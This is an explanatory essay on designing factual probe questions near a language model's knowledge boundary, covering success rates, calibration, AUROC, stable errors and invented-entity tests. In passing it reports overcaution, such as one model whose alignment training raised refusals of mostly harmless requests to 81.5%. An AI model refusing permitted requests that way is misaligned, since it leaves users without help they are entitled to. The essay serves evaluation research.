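# Writing factual questions at the edge of what a language model knows

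## What it means for a question to sit at the edge of a model's knowledge

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn facts unevenly from the text they train on. Evaluators use probes, which are short factual questions with one checkable answer each, to find out which facts the target model (the model under test) can produce. They also use probes to measure how well the model assesses its own answers, either by assigning low confidence to a guess or by declining to answer (abstention).

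*Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) introduced SimpleQA, a widely used set of 4,326 such questions. One asks who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010 (Michio Sugeno). The question writers had to ask "which city" instead of "where", because "Where did Barack and Michelle Obama meet?" has at least two right answers, Chicago and a law firm. A model takes such a test closed-book, which means it answers from its parameters, the numbers set during training, without search, tools or supplied documents. *SimpleQA Verified* (2025), a cleaned set of 1,000 of these questions, keeps this format because it isolates stored knowledge from outside aids.

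Boundary questions are ones that the target model gets right on some attempts and wrong on others. Many other questions are clear-cut. For example, the model names the capital of France on every attempt, and it cannot have learned the birthplace of a person the question writer invented.

### Measuring answers and confidence

A model usually draws each word at random from a probability distribution, so one attempt at a probe shows only one of the answers it might give. The success rate is the share of correct answers when the same model answers the same probe many times under fixed settings. For example, seven correct answers in ten runs give a success rate of 0.7. A boundary question has a success rate well away from both 0 and 1, for instance between 0.2 and 0.8.

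Stated confidence is the probability the model gives that its answer is right, as in "Michio Sugeno, 80%". It is an imperfect measure. Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, asked two recent models to rate the same answers again in equivalent words, and 4% to 9% of the ratings crossed an 80% threshold. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, found that stated confidence predicted whether a model would later stand by its answer better than it predicted whether the answer was right.

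A model is calibrated when its confidence matches its accuracy, so of forty answers given at 75% confidence, thirty are right. Expected calibration error measures the mismatch. The evaluator groups answers by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps, weighted by group size. If 60 answers given at 90% confidence are 80% right, and 40 answers given at 50% confidence are 45% right, the error is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.08.

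Resolution is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, regardless of the actual confidence values. The usual measure is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. If the right answers have confidences of 90% and 60% and the wrong ones 70% and 40%, the right answer has the higher confidence in three of the four pairs, so AUROC is 0.75. Perfect ranking gives 1 and random ranking gives 0.5.

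The Brier score is the mean squared difference between confidence and outcome, where a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. An answer given at 80% confidence scores 0.04 if right and 0.64 if wrong. Lower scores are better, and the score reflects both calibration and resolution.

*Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (2026) stresses that calibration and resolution can vary independently. Poor calibration leads a user to misread the confidence figure, while zero resolution means the figure carries no information. In a small test by Meyer and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 5 judged its answers in a separate step instead of stating confidence along with them. AUROC rose from 0.937 to 0.959, but expected calibration error worsened from 0.048 to 0.075. The model made only eight errors on the 99 questions, so these figures illustrate the distinction better than they rank the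 two methods.

### Three probes, ten runs each

Suppose an evaluator asks a model three questions, ten times each. The model correctly answers who wrote a famous novel all ten times and who designed a provincial theatre five times, but it never correctly answers who won a minor prize in 1987.

The ten correct answers on authorship show firm recall under these settings, but they don't show a success rate of exactly 1, since a probe with a true success rate of 0.74 would still produce ten right answers in a row about one time in twenty. They are also of little use for judging the model's confidence, because a model that states 95% here looks well calibrated even if it states 95% about everything. *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models* (2025) explains that when answers are nearly always right or nearly always wrong, there is little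 uncertainty about correctness for confidence to reduce.

A model that states 95% confidence on every question is overconfident on the theatre question. If it were calibrated, its stated confidence would average about 50% over the ten runs. Five correct answers in ten runs give only a rough estimate of the true rate, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.19 to 0.81, and they don't explain why the answer varies.

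A model that scores zero out of ten on the prize question may have given ten different names, given one wrong name ten times, or refused ten times (how to score refusals is a separate problem). Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, distinguishes scattered errors from repeated ones by measuring the chance that two wrong answers, drawn at random from the runs, are the same. If wrong answer *a* appears *n*ₐ times among *n* wrong answers, this chance is the sum over all *a* of *n*ₐ(*n*ₐ − 1) / [*n*(*n* − 1)]. Ten different names give 0, one name ten times gives 1, and a split of six and four gives 0.47. A wrong answer that the model gives nearly every time is a stable error.

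Half of the thirty pooled answers are right. A model that assigns 50% confidence to all thirty has an expected calibration error of 0, an AUROC of 0.5 and a Brier score of 0.25. A model that assigns 100% on the novel, 50% on the theatre and 0% on the prize also has a calibration error of 0, but its AUROC is 0.94 and its Brier score is 0.083. Both models assign 50% to every answer on the theatre probe, so their confidence doesn't separate right answers from wrong ones there. The second model's advantage comes entirely from the clear-cut probes, so a high AUROC over a mixed set is no evidence of good judgement at the boundary.

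### A band that moves with the conditions

The edge of a model's knowledge is better thought of as a band than as a line. A model's success rate on a question can take any value from 0 to 1, so somebody has to pick the threshold at which the model counts as knowing the answer. Wang and Lu (2026) treat the edge as a line in *Knowledge Boundary Discovery for Large Language Models*, where they define it by two types of question, those the model can confidently answer and those it cannot.

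Whether a question falls in the band also depends on how the model's answers are generated. In *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, a study of mathematics and code, Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026) define the success rate for a question together with a decoding policy, the rule that turns the model's probabilities into text. The main setting in that rule is temperature, which controls how much chance enters. Suppose a question has two possible one-word answers, and at temperature 1 the model gives the right one a probability of 45% and the wrong one 55%. The success rate is then 0.45. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 leaves the model itself unchanged but widens the gap between the answers, so the rate drops to 0.40. At temperature 0 the rate is 0, because the model always takes the likelier word.

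Wording also affects which questions sit at the edge of a model's knowledge. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) rephrased benchmark questions, checked that the meaning was unchanged, and ran 13 models with the randomness switched off. GPT-4.1 scored 38.3% on the original SimpleQA questions and averaged 37.4% over the rephrasings. The scores were close because gains and losses cancelled out, but in about 30% of the sets of equivalent questions, its answers received at least two different grades out of correct, incorrect and not attempted.

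Thinking, the intermediate reasoning text that many models produce before a final answer, can help even with questions that need no reasoning. *Thinking to Recall* (Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues, 2026) switched thinking on and off in three models, with the same parameters in both modes, and sampled up to 100 answers per question. With thinking on, the models reached correct answers that were practically out of reach without it. Part of the effect does not depend on what the thinking contains. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 20.6% on SimpleQA Verified without thinking and 26.2% when its reasoning text was replaced with "Let me think." repeated to the same length. A claim that a probe is a boundary question is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the model, the wording, the temperature and the thinking mode.

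### Two senses of "uncertain"

Suppose an evaluator repeatedly asks two models for the opening years of twenty small railway stations. The first model always gives the same year for a given station, and it is right for ten of them. The second model's answers vary for every station, and it gives the right year on about half the runs for each. Both models score about ten out of twenty in a single pass, but repeated runs show the difference. The first has a success rate of 1 on ten questions and 0 on the other ten, while the second has a rate near 0.5 on all twenty. These are boundary questions, in the sense defined above, only for the second model.

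Both models, though, should state about 50% confidence, as long as the first has no information that distinguishes the ten stations it gets right. Uncertainty about one answer that varies from run to run differs from uncertainty about a class of similar questions, half of which the model gets right with steady answers. A stated confidence of 50% can be well calibrated even if the answer never changes. An evaluator who measured confidence by agreement between runs would assign the first model 100% confidence on every question, although half its answers are wrong.

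When Wei and colleagues asked models each SimpleQA question 100 times, a model's most common answer was more likely to be right the more often it came up. But models also repeat some wrong answers consistently, and these stable errors are not rare. In the study by Meyer and colleagues, three further samples all repeated the error in four of one model's nine wrong answers and two of the other's eight. *Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) counted an error as stable when 15 sampled answers all meant the same as the model's single most likely one. Across nine models of different sizes, larger models made far fewer errors that varied between samples, but stable errors stayed about as frequent or became slightly more so. Thinking may add to the problem. Althoubi found that, with identical parameters, thinking made wrong answers coincide more often in all ten comparisons. Those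 comparisons covered mathematics and multiple-choice questions, and it is not yet known whether the same holds for open factual recall.

### Why a stable error resembles knowledge

Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, offer an explanation based on the model's internal processing. Barack Obama's name often appears near the word Chicago in text. A model that has learned this association may complete "Barack Obama was born in the city of" with Chicago, when the answer is Honolulu. In that case it has retrieved a strong association of the kind that produces correct answers to other questions about Obama, rather than making something up because it found nothing.

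The study tested this idea by blocking the path that carries information about the person or thing in the question to the point where the model produces its answer, then measuring how far the output shifted. It classed an error as association-driven if the output shifted more than it did for the average correct answer. For a Llama model, methods that try to spot errors from internal signals reached an AUROC (where 0.5 is chance) of 0.86 to 0.93 on the other errors, but only 0.48 to 0.69 on the association-driven ones. The internal signals appear to reflect that the model is recalling something, and recall looks much the same whether or not the answer is true.

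These researchers grouped errors by mechanism and did not check whether they recur from run to run, so applying their findings to stable errors is an inference. Tan and colleagues provide more direct evidence. For Llama 3.1 8B on science questions, the AUROC of a detector that relies on disagreement between samples fell from 0.88 on varying errors to 0.46 on stable ones. A classifier trained on the model's internal states fell less, from 0.92 to 0.79, so those states still carry some information about whether an answer is wrong, though less than for varying errors. Comparing answers with another model's is often a better way to detect stable errors. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B made a stable one.

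### Why a success rate may be intermediate

A model can answer a question correctly half the time for quite different reasons. Its memory of the answer may be weak, so that it gives the right answer on some runs and many different wrong ones on the rest. Or it may alternate between two answers. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (Gekhman, Yona and colleagues, 2024), a model asked for the capital of Toledo District in Belize sometimes gave the correct answer, Punta Gorda, and sometimes Belmopan, the national capital.

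The knowledge may also be partial. A model that has the right decade but not the year, and picks evenly among the ten years, will be right one time in ten. If it has narrowed the choice to two years, it will be right half the time. Graders have to decide how to treat an answer such as "the 1990s". *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) labels answers that are correct at the wrong level of detail "partially" correct and leaves them out of the success rate. Finally, the model may be making an informed guess. When asked what Scott McGrew does for a living, the model in the 2024 study answered film director, actor, musician and, correctly, journalist. The correct answer may come from a faint memory, or the model may have listed likely occupations and happened to include the right one.

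### Two classifications of what a model knows

*Knowledge Boundary of Large Language Models*, a survey by Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025), starts from a piece of knowledge and all the question-and-answer pairs that could express it. It defines three boundaries, each inside the next. The outward boundary encloses what the model gets right on every phrasing that somebody has tried. The parametric boundary encloses what it would get right on at least one possible phrasing, and the universal boundary encloses everything humans know. The model counts as right when it gives the correct answer a probability above a chosen threshold.

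Knowledge falls into four types relative to a model. With prompt-agnostic known knowledge, the model answers correctly on every phrasing tried. With prompt-sensitive known knowledge, it fails on some of those phrasings, but at least one phrasing exists on which it answers correctly. With model-specific unknown knowledge, it fails on every possible phrasing, although people know the answer. With model-agnostic unknown knowledge, people don't know the answer either.

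In the 2024 study, Gekhman and colleagues classify individual questions by how a model answers them. They gave each question to PaLM 2-S, a Google model, preceded by each of ten different sets of four worked examples. For each set, they recorded the model's most likely answer (temperature 0) and 16 sampled answers (temperature 0.5), for a total of 170 answers per question. The shares below are for EntityQuestions, a collection of questions built from templates.

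| Category | Most likely answer, over ten prompts | 160 sampled answers | Share of questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | always right | no condition | 24% |
| MaybeKnown | right for some prompts | no condition | 23% |
| WeaklyKnown | never right | at least one right | 17% |
| Unknown | never right | never right | 36% |

The schemes vary different parts of the prompt. Suppose a model always answers a question correctly under one wording and never under another. Li and colleagues would call that one piece of prompt-sensitive knowledge. The 2024 scheme holds the wording fixed and changes only the worked examples around it, so it would classify one version of the question as HighlyKnown and the other as Unknown. The survey's definitions can't be fully checked, since nobody can try every possible phrasing. The 2024 scheme's four levels are usable because they are defined relative to 170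 answers, but a single correct answer is enough to move a question out of Unknown. If a pure guess is right one time in fifty and the samples are independent, 160 samples will include at least one correct answer with a probability of 96%.

Neither scheme has a separate category for stable errors, where the model keeps giving the same wrong answer. PaLM 2-S answered Louisiana, New Mexico, Washington and Texas when asked where Benedict is located, and the question counts as Unknown. It would also count as Unknown if the model had answered Louisiana 170 times. The levels also match the boundary band only loosely. A question that the model gets right in one of 160 samples is WeaklyKnown, with a success rate of 0.006, so an evaluator who wants questions with success rates between 0.2 and 0.8 has to select on the success rate itself.

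## Choosing the mix of clear-cut and boundary questions

Before writing any questions, an evaluator has to decide how many should be clear-cut for the target model and how many should lie at the boundary. The two kinds test different abilities, and boundary questions need many more answers to produce a result.

A clear-cut question has a known right behaviour. The model should name the capital of France, and it should decline to name the birthplace of an invented person. One response is enough to expose a failure, since a model that names a birthplace must have made it up. Even a small set of questions is therefore informative. If a model fabricates answers to 30% of questions about invented people, ten questions have a 97% chance of catching at least one fabrication. If it declines all of 59 such questions, the evaluator can be 95% confident that its fabrication rate on such questions is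 below 5%. Repeating questions about well-known facts adds little, because the answers hardly vary. But clear-cut questions can't test graded confidence, the ability to tell a 60% chance of being right from a 90% chance, because the appropriate confidence is always close to 0% or 100%.

Boundary questions test graded confidence, but a single answer can't show whether the stated confidence was right. A calibrated model is wrong on three in ten of the answers it gives at 70% confidence, so one wrong answer at that level isn't evidence of poor calibration. The evaluator has to collect many answers and compare the average stated confidence with the share that are correct.

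### How many answers a calibration check needs

Suppose a model states 70% confidence on a group of questions but its true accuracy is 60%, so it overstates its accuracy by 10 points. The accuracy observed over *n* answers varies by chance, with a standard error of √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), where *p* is the true accuracy. A common rule of thumb is to treat a gap of two standard errors as real. Setting 2√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*) equal to 0.10 gives *n* = 400*p*(1 − *p*), which is 96 answers when *p* is 0.6.

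If the model states 99% confidence and is right 89% of the time, the same 10-point overstatement takes only about 39 answers to detect. About four of those answers would be wrong, whereas a model that was right 99% of the time would usually get all 39 right. The number of answers needed is highest, at 100, when true accuracy is 50%, in the middle of the boundary band.

These figures are minimums because, when the true gap equals two standard errors, the observed gap is smaller than that in about half of all tests. To detect the overstatement four times in five, the evaluator needs about 194 answers at 60% accuracy and 79 at 89%. Finding a 5-point overstatement takes four times as many answers as finding a 10-point one. The evaluator also needs separate answers for each confidence level, so checking for a 10-point overstatement at 60%, 70%, 80% and 90% takes at least 100 + 96 + 84 + 64 = 344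 answers.

The counts are correct only if every answer comes from a different question. Suppose the evaluator gets 96 answers by running 12 questions eight times each, on a topic where success rates average 0.6 with a standard deviation of 0.2. The choice of questions contributes 0.04/12 to the variance of the observed accuracy, and chance within questions contributes 0.20/96. The standard error rises from 0.05 to 0.074, so a 10-point overstatement is then less than two standard errors. The evaluator needs repeated runs to learn a question's success rate, but they can't replace a broad choice of questions.

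### Two sets with the same accuracy

Suppose a model averages 50% accuracy on two sets of 100 questions. In the coin-toss set, it has a 50% chance of getting each question right, so its score mostly falls between 40 and 60. In the all-or-nothing set, it always gets the same 50 questions right and the other 50 wrong, so it scores 50 on every run.

The table shows how four ways of stating confidence would score on each set if the model found no candidate answer to the questions it always gets wrong and couldn't tell a lucky run from an unlucky one. Each cell gives expected calibration error, AUROC and Brier score, in that order.

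| Confidence the model states | All-or-nothing set | Coin-toss set |
|---|---|---|
| 95% on everything | 0.45, 0.50, 0.45 | 0.45, 0.50, 0.45 |
| 50% on everything | 0, 0.50, 0.25 | 0, 0.50, 0.25 |
| 95% if it finds a candidate answer, 5% if not | 0.05, 1.00, 0.003 | 0.45, 0.50, 0.45 |
| The exact success rate | 0, 1.00, 0 | 0, 0.50, 0.25 |

Both sets reveal the miscalibration of a model that states 95% confidence on everything. The all-or-nothing set barely distinguishes a model whose confidence tracks its success rate on each question from one whose confidence depends only on whether it can produce an answer. On the coin-toss set, the second model is overconfident by 45 points.

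A model that always states 50% does exactly as well on the coin-toss set as one that accurately estimates its success rates. Boundary questions should therefore have success rates spread across the band, so that a model has to vary its confidence to do well.

The result also depends on the assumption about candidate answers. If the always-wrong half consists of stable errors, the crude model's confidence is 95% on those too, and its calibration error on the all-or-nothing set rises to 0.45. Questions that a model always gets wrong can therefore test for overconfidence, but the evaluator usually has to run the model to identify them.

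### How the mix limits resolution

Resolution depends on the questions as well as on the model. Suppose a judge's stated confidence is always the question's exact success rate, and the judge again cannot tell one run from another. Two questions have success rates *p* and *q*, with *p* higher than *q*. The chance that the model gets the *p* question right and the *q* question wrong is *p*(1 − *q*), and in that case the right answer has the higher confidence. The chance of the opposite result is *q*(1 − *p*), which is lower by *p* − *q*.

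When the average success rate is 0.5, the two chances add up to 0.5 on average over random pairs of questions, so the judge's AUROC is 0.5 plus the average gap between the two questions' success rates. Its Brier score is the average of *p*(1 − *p*), which is the best attainable without telling runs apart.

| Success rates in the set | Average gap | AUROC of the exact judge | Best Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
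| 0.02 or 0.98, in equal parts | 0.48 | 0.98 | 0.02 |
| Spread evenly from 0 to 1 | 0.33 | 0.83 | 0.17 |
| Spread evenly from 0.2 to 0.8 | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.22 |
| Spread evenly from 0.3 to 0.7 | 0.13 | 0.63 | 0.24 |

The judge is equally good in every row. Statisticians know the second row well. *0.83 is a Special AUC* (Win Vector LLC, 2020) derives the exact value, 5/6, by integration. *Use and Misuse of the Receiver Operating Characteristic Curve in Risk Prediction* (Cook, 2007) describes the same limit in medicine. If most people's ten-year risk of heart disease is close to 10%, even a perfectly calibrated prediction model reaches an AUROC of only 0.63. A model can have both perfect calibration and perfect resolution only when every true risk is 0 or 1.

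The limit is less strict for language models than for medical forecasts, because the model has already produced the answer it is judging. A model might state 80% confidence when it answers Punta Gorda and 30% when it answers Belmopan. It could then exceed the figures in the table and, in principle, reach an AUROC of 1 even on the coin-toss set.

Evidence that models can do this is weak so far. In *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness*, Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested five models on mathematics and science problems, using four certainty scores computed from the probabilities a model assigns to each piece of text as it writes. In every combination, the scores separated easy questions from hard ones better than they separated right from wrong answers to the same question. Several combinations did no better than chance at separating right from wrong answers. They didn't test stated confidence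 or simple factual recall.

Clear-cut questions can produce a high AUROC without good judgement at the boundary, as the probes about the novel, the theatre and the prize showed. Adding them also shrinks the difference in AUROC between good and poor judgement there. Suppose one judge states the exact success rate for every question, while another recognises clear-cut questions but states 50% on every boundary question. On a set with success rates spread evenly from 0.2 to 0.8, their AUROCs are 0.70 and 0.50. If the evaluator replaces half the set with questions that the model always or never gets right, in equal numbers, the AUROCs become 0.925 and 0.875. The difference drops from 0.20 to 0.05 because only a quarter of the pairs of right and wrong answers now consist of two boundary answers. An evaluator who mixes the two kinds should therefore report AUROC on the boundary questions separately.

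### Why scores from different sets can't be compared raw

Suppose one evaluator tests the exact judge on questions with success rates between 0.3 and 0.7, and the judge gets an AUROC of 0.63 and a Brier score of 0.24. Another evaluator tests a cruder judge on questions with success rates of 0.02 and 0.98. This judge gives 20% for the first group and 80% for the second, so it is 18 points off on every question. Yet it scores better on both measures, with an AUROC of 0.98 and a Brier score of 0.05. Calibration also shifts with difficulty, since judges tend to be overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones (the hard-easy effect).

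Published results show how hard such differences are to interpret. *Confidence-Based Adaptive Retrieval Fails Where It Matters Most* (2026), a study of medical questions, reports an AUROC of 0.891 on a set with 80.8% accuracy and 0.781 on one with 72.2%. AUROC collapsed on a set with 14.8% accuracy, where the study concludes that confidence carried no information about correctness. The mix may explain part of the collapse, because if a model guesses at similar odds on nearly every question, even a judge that knows those odds exactly scores close to 0.5. But the mix can't fully explain DeepSeek-V4-Pro's AUROC of 0.408 on the hard set, where it got 41.0% right, because such a judge never falls below 0.5. Separating the effect of the mix from that of poor confidence estimates would take a success rate for each question.

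A question set can also be too easy to measure resolution. *Decision and System One models in rheumatology* (2026) gives no AUROC for GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna because they made so few errors on specialist examination questions. With only four wrong answers, moving one of them in the confidence ranking can change AUROC by up to 0.25.

Medical statisticians have a partial remedy. In *Assessing Discriminative Performance at External Validation of Clinical Prediction Models*, Nieboer, van der Ploeg and Steyerberg (2016) simulated a prediction model whose predictions stayed correct while the patients became more alike. AUROC fell from 0.92 to 0.88. In another simulation, the patients became more varied and the predictions less accurate. AUROC stayed at 0.92, but correct predictions would have reached 0.96 on those patients.

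The remedy is to calculate the AUROC that the predictions would have if all the predicted probabilities were correct, and to compare the observed AUROC with that benchmark. An evaluator can do this for a language model by treating each stated confidence as the true chance of a right answer and simulating outcomes many times. The evaluator still has to check calibration, because a model that gives 95% confidence on every question has a benchmark of 0.5 and meets it.

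An evaluator who has measured success rates can correct Brier scores more directly. If a model states the same confidence on every run of a question, its expected Brier score is the best attainable score plus the average squared distance between its confidence and the success rate. Subtracting the best attainable score leaves 0 for the exact judge above and 0.03 for the cruder one, which ranks them correctly.

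Some tests adjust accuracy for question difficulty instead. *KGHaluBench* (Robertson, Liang and colleagues, 2026) generates new questions at random for each assessment, so one model may get a harder set than another. It estimates difficulty from how well known the subject is and which facts the question asks for, then scales accuracy to match. This makes accuracy scores fairer if the estimates are good, but it doesn't correct AUROC or calibration.

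### What unknowable questions measure

Questions that only an eyewitness could answer seem like ideal clear-cut items. *Confidence Bench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) includes 50 of them in a private set of 200 multiple-choice questions. One is about the colour of a kiosk on a particular street corner in Madrid on 1 April 2026. The other 150 cover spatial reasoning, precise calculation and recalling single words from well-known books.

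Fifteen models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each answered the whole set three times, stating a probability with every answer. Every question had four options, and the prompt explained that 25 means a random guess. A model that guesses at random and always states 25% has an expected Brier score of 0.1875. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview did best, at 0.103, close to the 0.105 of a human volunteer who had internet access and one minute per question. Five models scored worse than the 0.1875 expected from random guessing, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite came last at 0.367.

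On the unknowable questions, the stronger models gave confidences of about 25%, which would be right for pure guessing. But they answered far more than 25% correctly, so they counted as underconfident. This was probably because some options were more plausible than others; for example, some colours are more common for kiosks. The volunteer got 28% of 50 questions right, which is consistent with pure guessing because the standard error is about six points.

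An unknowable question with four options is therefore not clear-cut, and its success rate may be well above 0.25. An open question about the same kiosk's colour would be harder to guess, but there are so few common colours that a model would still have a fair chance of being right. Asking for a name or an exact date is safer because those are harder to guess.

The unknowable questions also affect the overall score. Even if guesses on them succeeded exactly one time in four, a model that answered the other 150 questions correctly and with full confidence would have a Brier score of 0.047. The score depends on refusals too, each of which ffrench-Constant and colleagues counted as a random answer at 25% confidence. Most refusals came on the word-recall questions, and most of those were about copyright, so a model may have known the word it declined to quote.

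### What invented entities measure

A question about an invented person, company or species has no true answer for a model to guess. Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025) built two collections of invented names for *HalluLens*. For the first, they mixed parts of real names of animals, plants, bacteria and medicines to make new ones, such as the animal name *Penapis lusitanica*, and checked databases to confirm that the new names weren't real. For the second, they had language models make up businesses, events and products, then searched the web to confirm that the names were unused. Because models often recognise their own inventions, two models proposed names and a third combined them.

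The researchers asked 13 models from 2024 for information about these things and counted how often a model treated them as real. They also asked short questions based on Wikipedia articles, which the models had very probably seen in training. The table shows four of the models. The first column averages the two collections.

| Model | Treated invented things as real | Declined real questions | Answered real questions correctly |
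|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 7% | 57% | 32% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 13% | 83% | 9% |
| GPT-4o | 42% | 4% | 53% |
| Mistral 7B | 86% | 8% | 17% |

A test that contains only invented things can't distinguish a model that recognizes what it doesn't know from one that refuses most questions. Llama 3.1 8B declined 87% of the questions about invented things and GPT-4o declined 58%, so on those questions alone Llama looks much more reliable. But Llama also declined 83% of the questions about real things, while GPT-4o declined 4%, which means Llama's caution was barely selective. The comparison is somewhat unfair to Llama, which was right to decline some questions about real things because it got nearly half of its attempted answers wrong.

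*Lost in Diffusion* (2026) found a similar case on the same kind of test, where LLaDA2.0-mini treated 39% of invented things as real, compared with 80% for Ling-mini-2.0. LLaDA2.0-mini began 71% of its refusals with one of two stock phrases, such as "As of now, there is no...". The researchers couldn't tell whether the model was better at recognising what it didn't know or had just learned to refuse more.

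The result also depends on how the evaluator invents the names. All 13 models accepted the mixed names more often than the names that language models had made up. GPT-4o accepted 66% of the mixed names and 19% of the made-up ones. A genus and a species name that each exist separately may look familiar to a model, while an invented bookshop in Hong Kong gives it little to recognise.

A question about an invented thing is also more demanding when its wording takes the thing's existence for granted. For *PhantomBench*, Jung and Gonen (2026) created more than 60,000 terms and names by recombining parts of real ones, and kept only those that never appear in a text collection of over two trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). Six models treated the invented terms and names as real 16% of the time on average when asked whether they exist, and 33% of the time when asked what they mean. For Gemini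 2.5 Pro, the rate on invented terms rose from 3% to 35%.

Jung and Gonen also propose using invented concepts as a stand-in for rare real ones. Across 64 combinations of model, question type and dataset, abstention rates on invented concepts correlated at 0.76 with those on rare concepts and at 0.32 with those on common ones. This supports using invented concepts to predict how readily a model will decline when a real subject is obscure. It doesn't show that the model's confidence is calibrated when it does answer. Some of the correlation may also reflect that some models decline more often in general, since the three models that declined most on invented concepts also tended to decline more on common ones.

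Training can improve how a model handles questions about invented entities without improving how it handles questions about real ones. *Apertus 1.5* (2026), the report on an open family of models, found that abstention on invented entities more than tripled in the 8-billion-parameter version, but hallucination on short questions about real entities did not fall. Alignment training also raised that version's refusal rate on a set of mostly harmless requests from 3.6% to 81.5%. To learn how a model handles partial knowledge, evaluators have to ask about real things it partly knows.

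### Matching the mix to the purpose

The results above suggest screening for fabrication by pairing invented things with well-known real ones of the same type and asking about both in the same words. A model passes if it declines the questions about invented things and answers those about real ones. Graders should also read the refusals, because Jung and Gonen checked 64 by hand and found that 17% contained false or made-up information about related things.

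Setting an abstention threshold, the confidence below which a model should decline to answer, calls for a different mix. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, give two conditions for a threshold *t*. The share of answered questions that the model gets right should be at least *t*, and the share of declined questions that it could have answered correctly should be below *t*.

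Clear-cut questions hardly test these conditions. If every question has a success rate of 2% or 98%, an exact judge makes the same decisions at a threshold of 10% as at 90%. Easy questions can also hide bad decisions. Suppose the threshold is 75% and the model answers 60 questions it always gets right and 40 it gets right half the time. Its overall accuracy is 80%, so it meets the first condition, although it should have declined all 40. The evaluator needs questions with success rates just above and just below the threshold. By the earlier formula, it takes about 91 answers to show that a group of answers is right only 65% of the time instead of the required 75%.

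The right threshold depends on how much worse a wrong answer is than a refusal. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5.1 abstains less often than Mythos 5 on closed-book factual questions and gives more correct and more incorrect answers. Its net score is slightly lower than Mythos 5's, but could be higher under a scoring rule that penalizes errors less.

Ranking models is harder because the same questions give each model a different mix. A question at one model's boundary may be trivial for a stronger model and hopeless for a weaker one. If an evaluator selects questions from one model's boundary band, that model has the narrowest spread of success rates and so the lowest limit on its AUROC. A fairer set is the same for all models and covers a wide range of difficulty. It shouldn't contain many questions that every model gets right or every model gets wrong, since these can't separate the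 models. Item response theory formalizes this point. Near 50% accuracy, detecting a 10-point difference between two models at two standard errors takes about 200 questions, or fewer if the models tend to get the same questions right.

| Purpose | Mix | Rough minimum | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screening for fabrication | Clear-cut only: invented things and well-known real ones, in equal numbers | 60 questions of each | A model that declines everything passes the invented half |
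| Measuring calibration | Mostly boundary questions, with success rates spread from 0.2 to 0.8 | 100 answers at each confidence level, from different questions | Clear-cut questions improve AUROC and Brier scores without showing graded confidence |
| Setting an abstention threshold | Boundary questions with success rates on both sides of the threshold, plus some invented things | 100 answers on each side, close to the threshold | Easy questions lift overall accuracy above the threshold |
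| Ranking models | One common set with a wide range of difficulty | 200 questions for a 10-point difference in accuracy | Selection based on one model's boundary distorts the comparison |

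## Why question writers misjudge what a model knows

An evaluator writing boundary questions has to guess which ones qualify before the model has answered them. How hard a question looks is an unreliable guide, because the model may get a hard-looking question right on every run and give the same wrong answer every time to one that looks easy. Several different mistakes lead to bad guesses, some by making the evaluator overestimate what the model knows and others by making them underestimate it.

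### Facts that are obscure only to people

Few people could give the diameter of the golden sphere in Auroville, an experimental town in southern India. Mosolova and Seddah (2026), in *When Trivia Is Not Trivial*, included this question in a multiple-choice quiz for 30 models, and all 30 answered correctly. Only four correctly identified what appears on the pin that Katniss, the heroine of *The Hunger Games*, receives from a merchant. Random guessing among the four options would have produced seven or eight correct answers.

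A writer who expects the sphere to be harder than the pin is thinking of how people come across facts. Far more people have seen the film than have been to Auroville. But a model learns from text, and reference works probably state the size of a monument more often than they describe a film prop. Mosolova and Seddah suggest a similar explanation, though they didn't test it. The format may also have mattered, because the researchers compared the probabilities each model gave to the four options instead of having it write an answer. An open question about the pin might give a different result.

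### The writer's own knowledge

Suppose the question is "What is the name of the football ground in Leiston?" (Victory Road). Someone who lives in Leiston, a small English town, would call this easy, while a writer who had to look it up would call it hard. The model's success rate doesn't depend on who wrote the question, so at least one of them is wrong about how hard it is for the model.

Psychologists and economists call the resident's mistake the curse of knowledge. In *The Curse of Knowledge in Economic Settings*, Camerer, Loewenstein and Weber (1989) described how better-informed people fail to set aside what they know when predicting others' judgements. Seeing the answer can have this effect. In *Adult Egocentrism*, Kelley and Jacoby (1996) found that people who tried to solve an anagram judged its difficulty for others more accurately than people who saw the solution alongside it.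 Someone who writes probes from a source document is in the second group's position, because they always see the answer first.

Professional examiners also misjudge how hard questions are. To set a pass mark by the Angoff method, they estimate what share of barely qualified candidates would get each question right, then add up the estimates. Impara and Plake (1998), in *Teachers' Ability to Estimate Item Difficulty*, asked 26 teachers to make such estimates for their own students on a district science test. The teachers weren't very accurate about their students as a whole, and they did worse on the borderline students. Question writers may have even less to go on, because the model whose answers they are predicting may have come out only last month, while these teachers had taught the students they were asked about.

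### Experience with older models

A writer who saw a model from 2023 fail to name the winner of the 2010 IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award might still think questions about minor awards are hard. Newer models may know many more of these awards' winners. They may know this one in particular because Wei and colleagues printed the question and its answer in their 2024 paper on SimpleQA.

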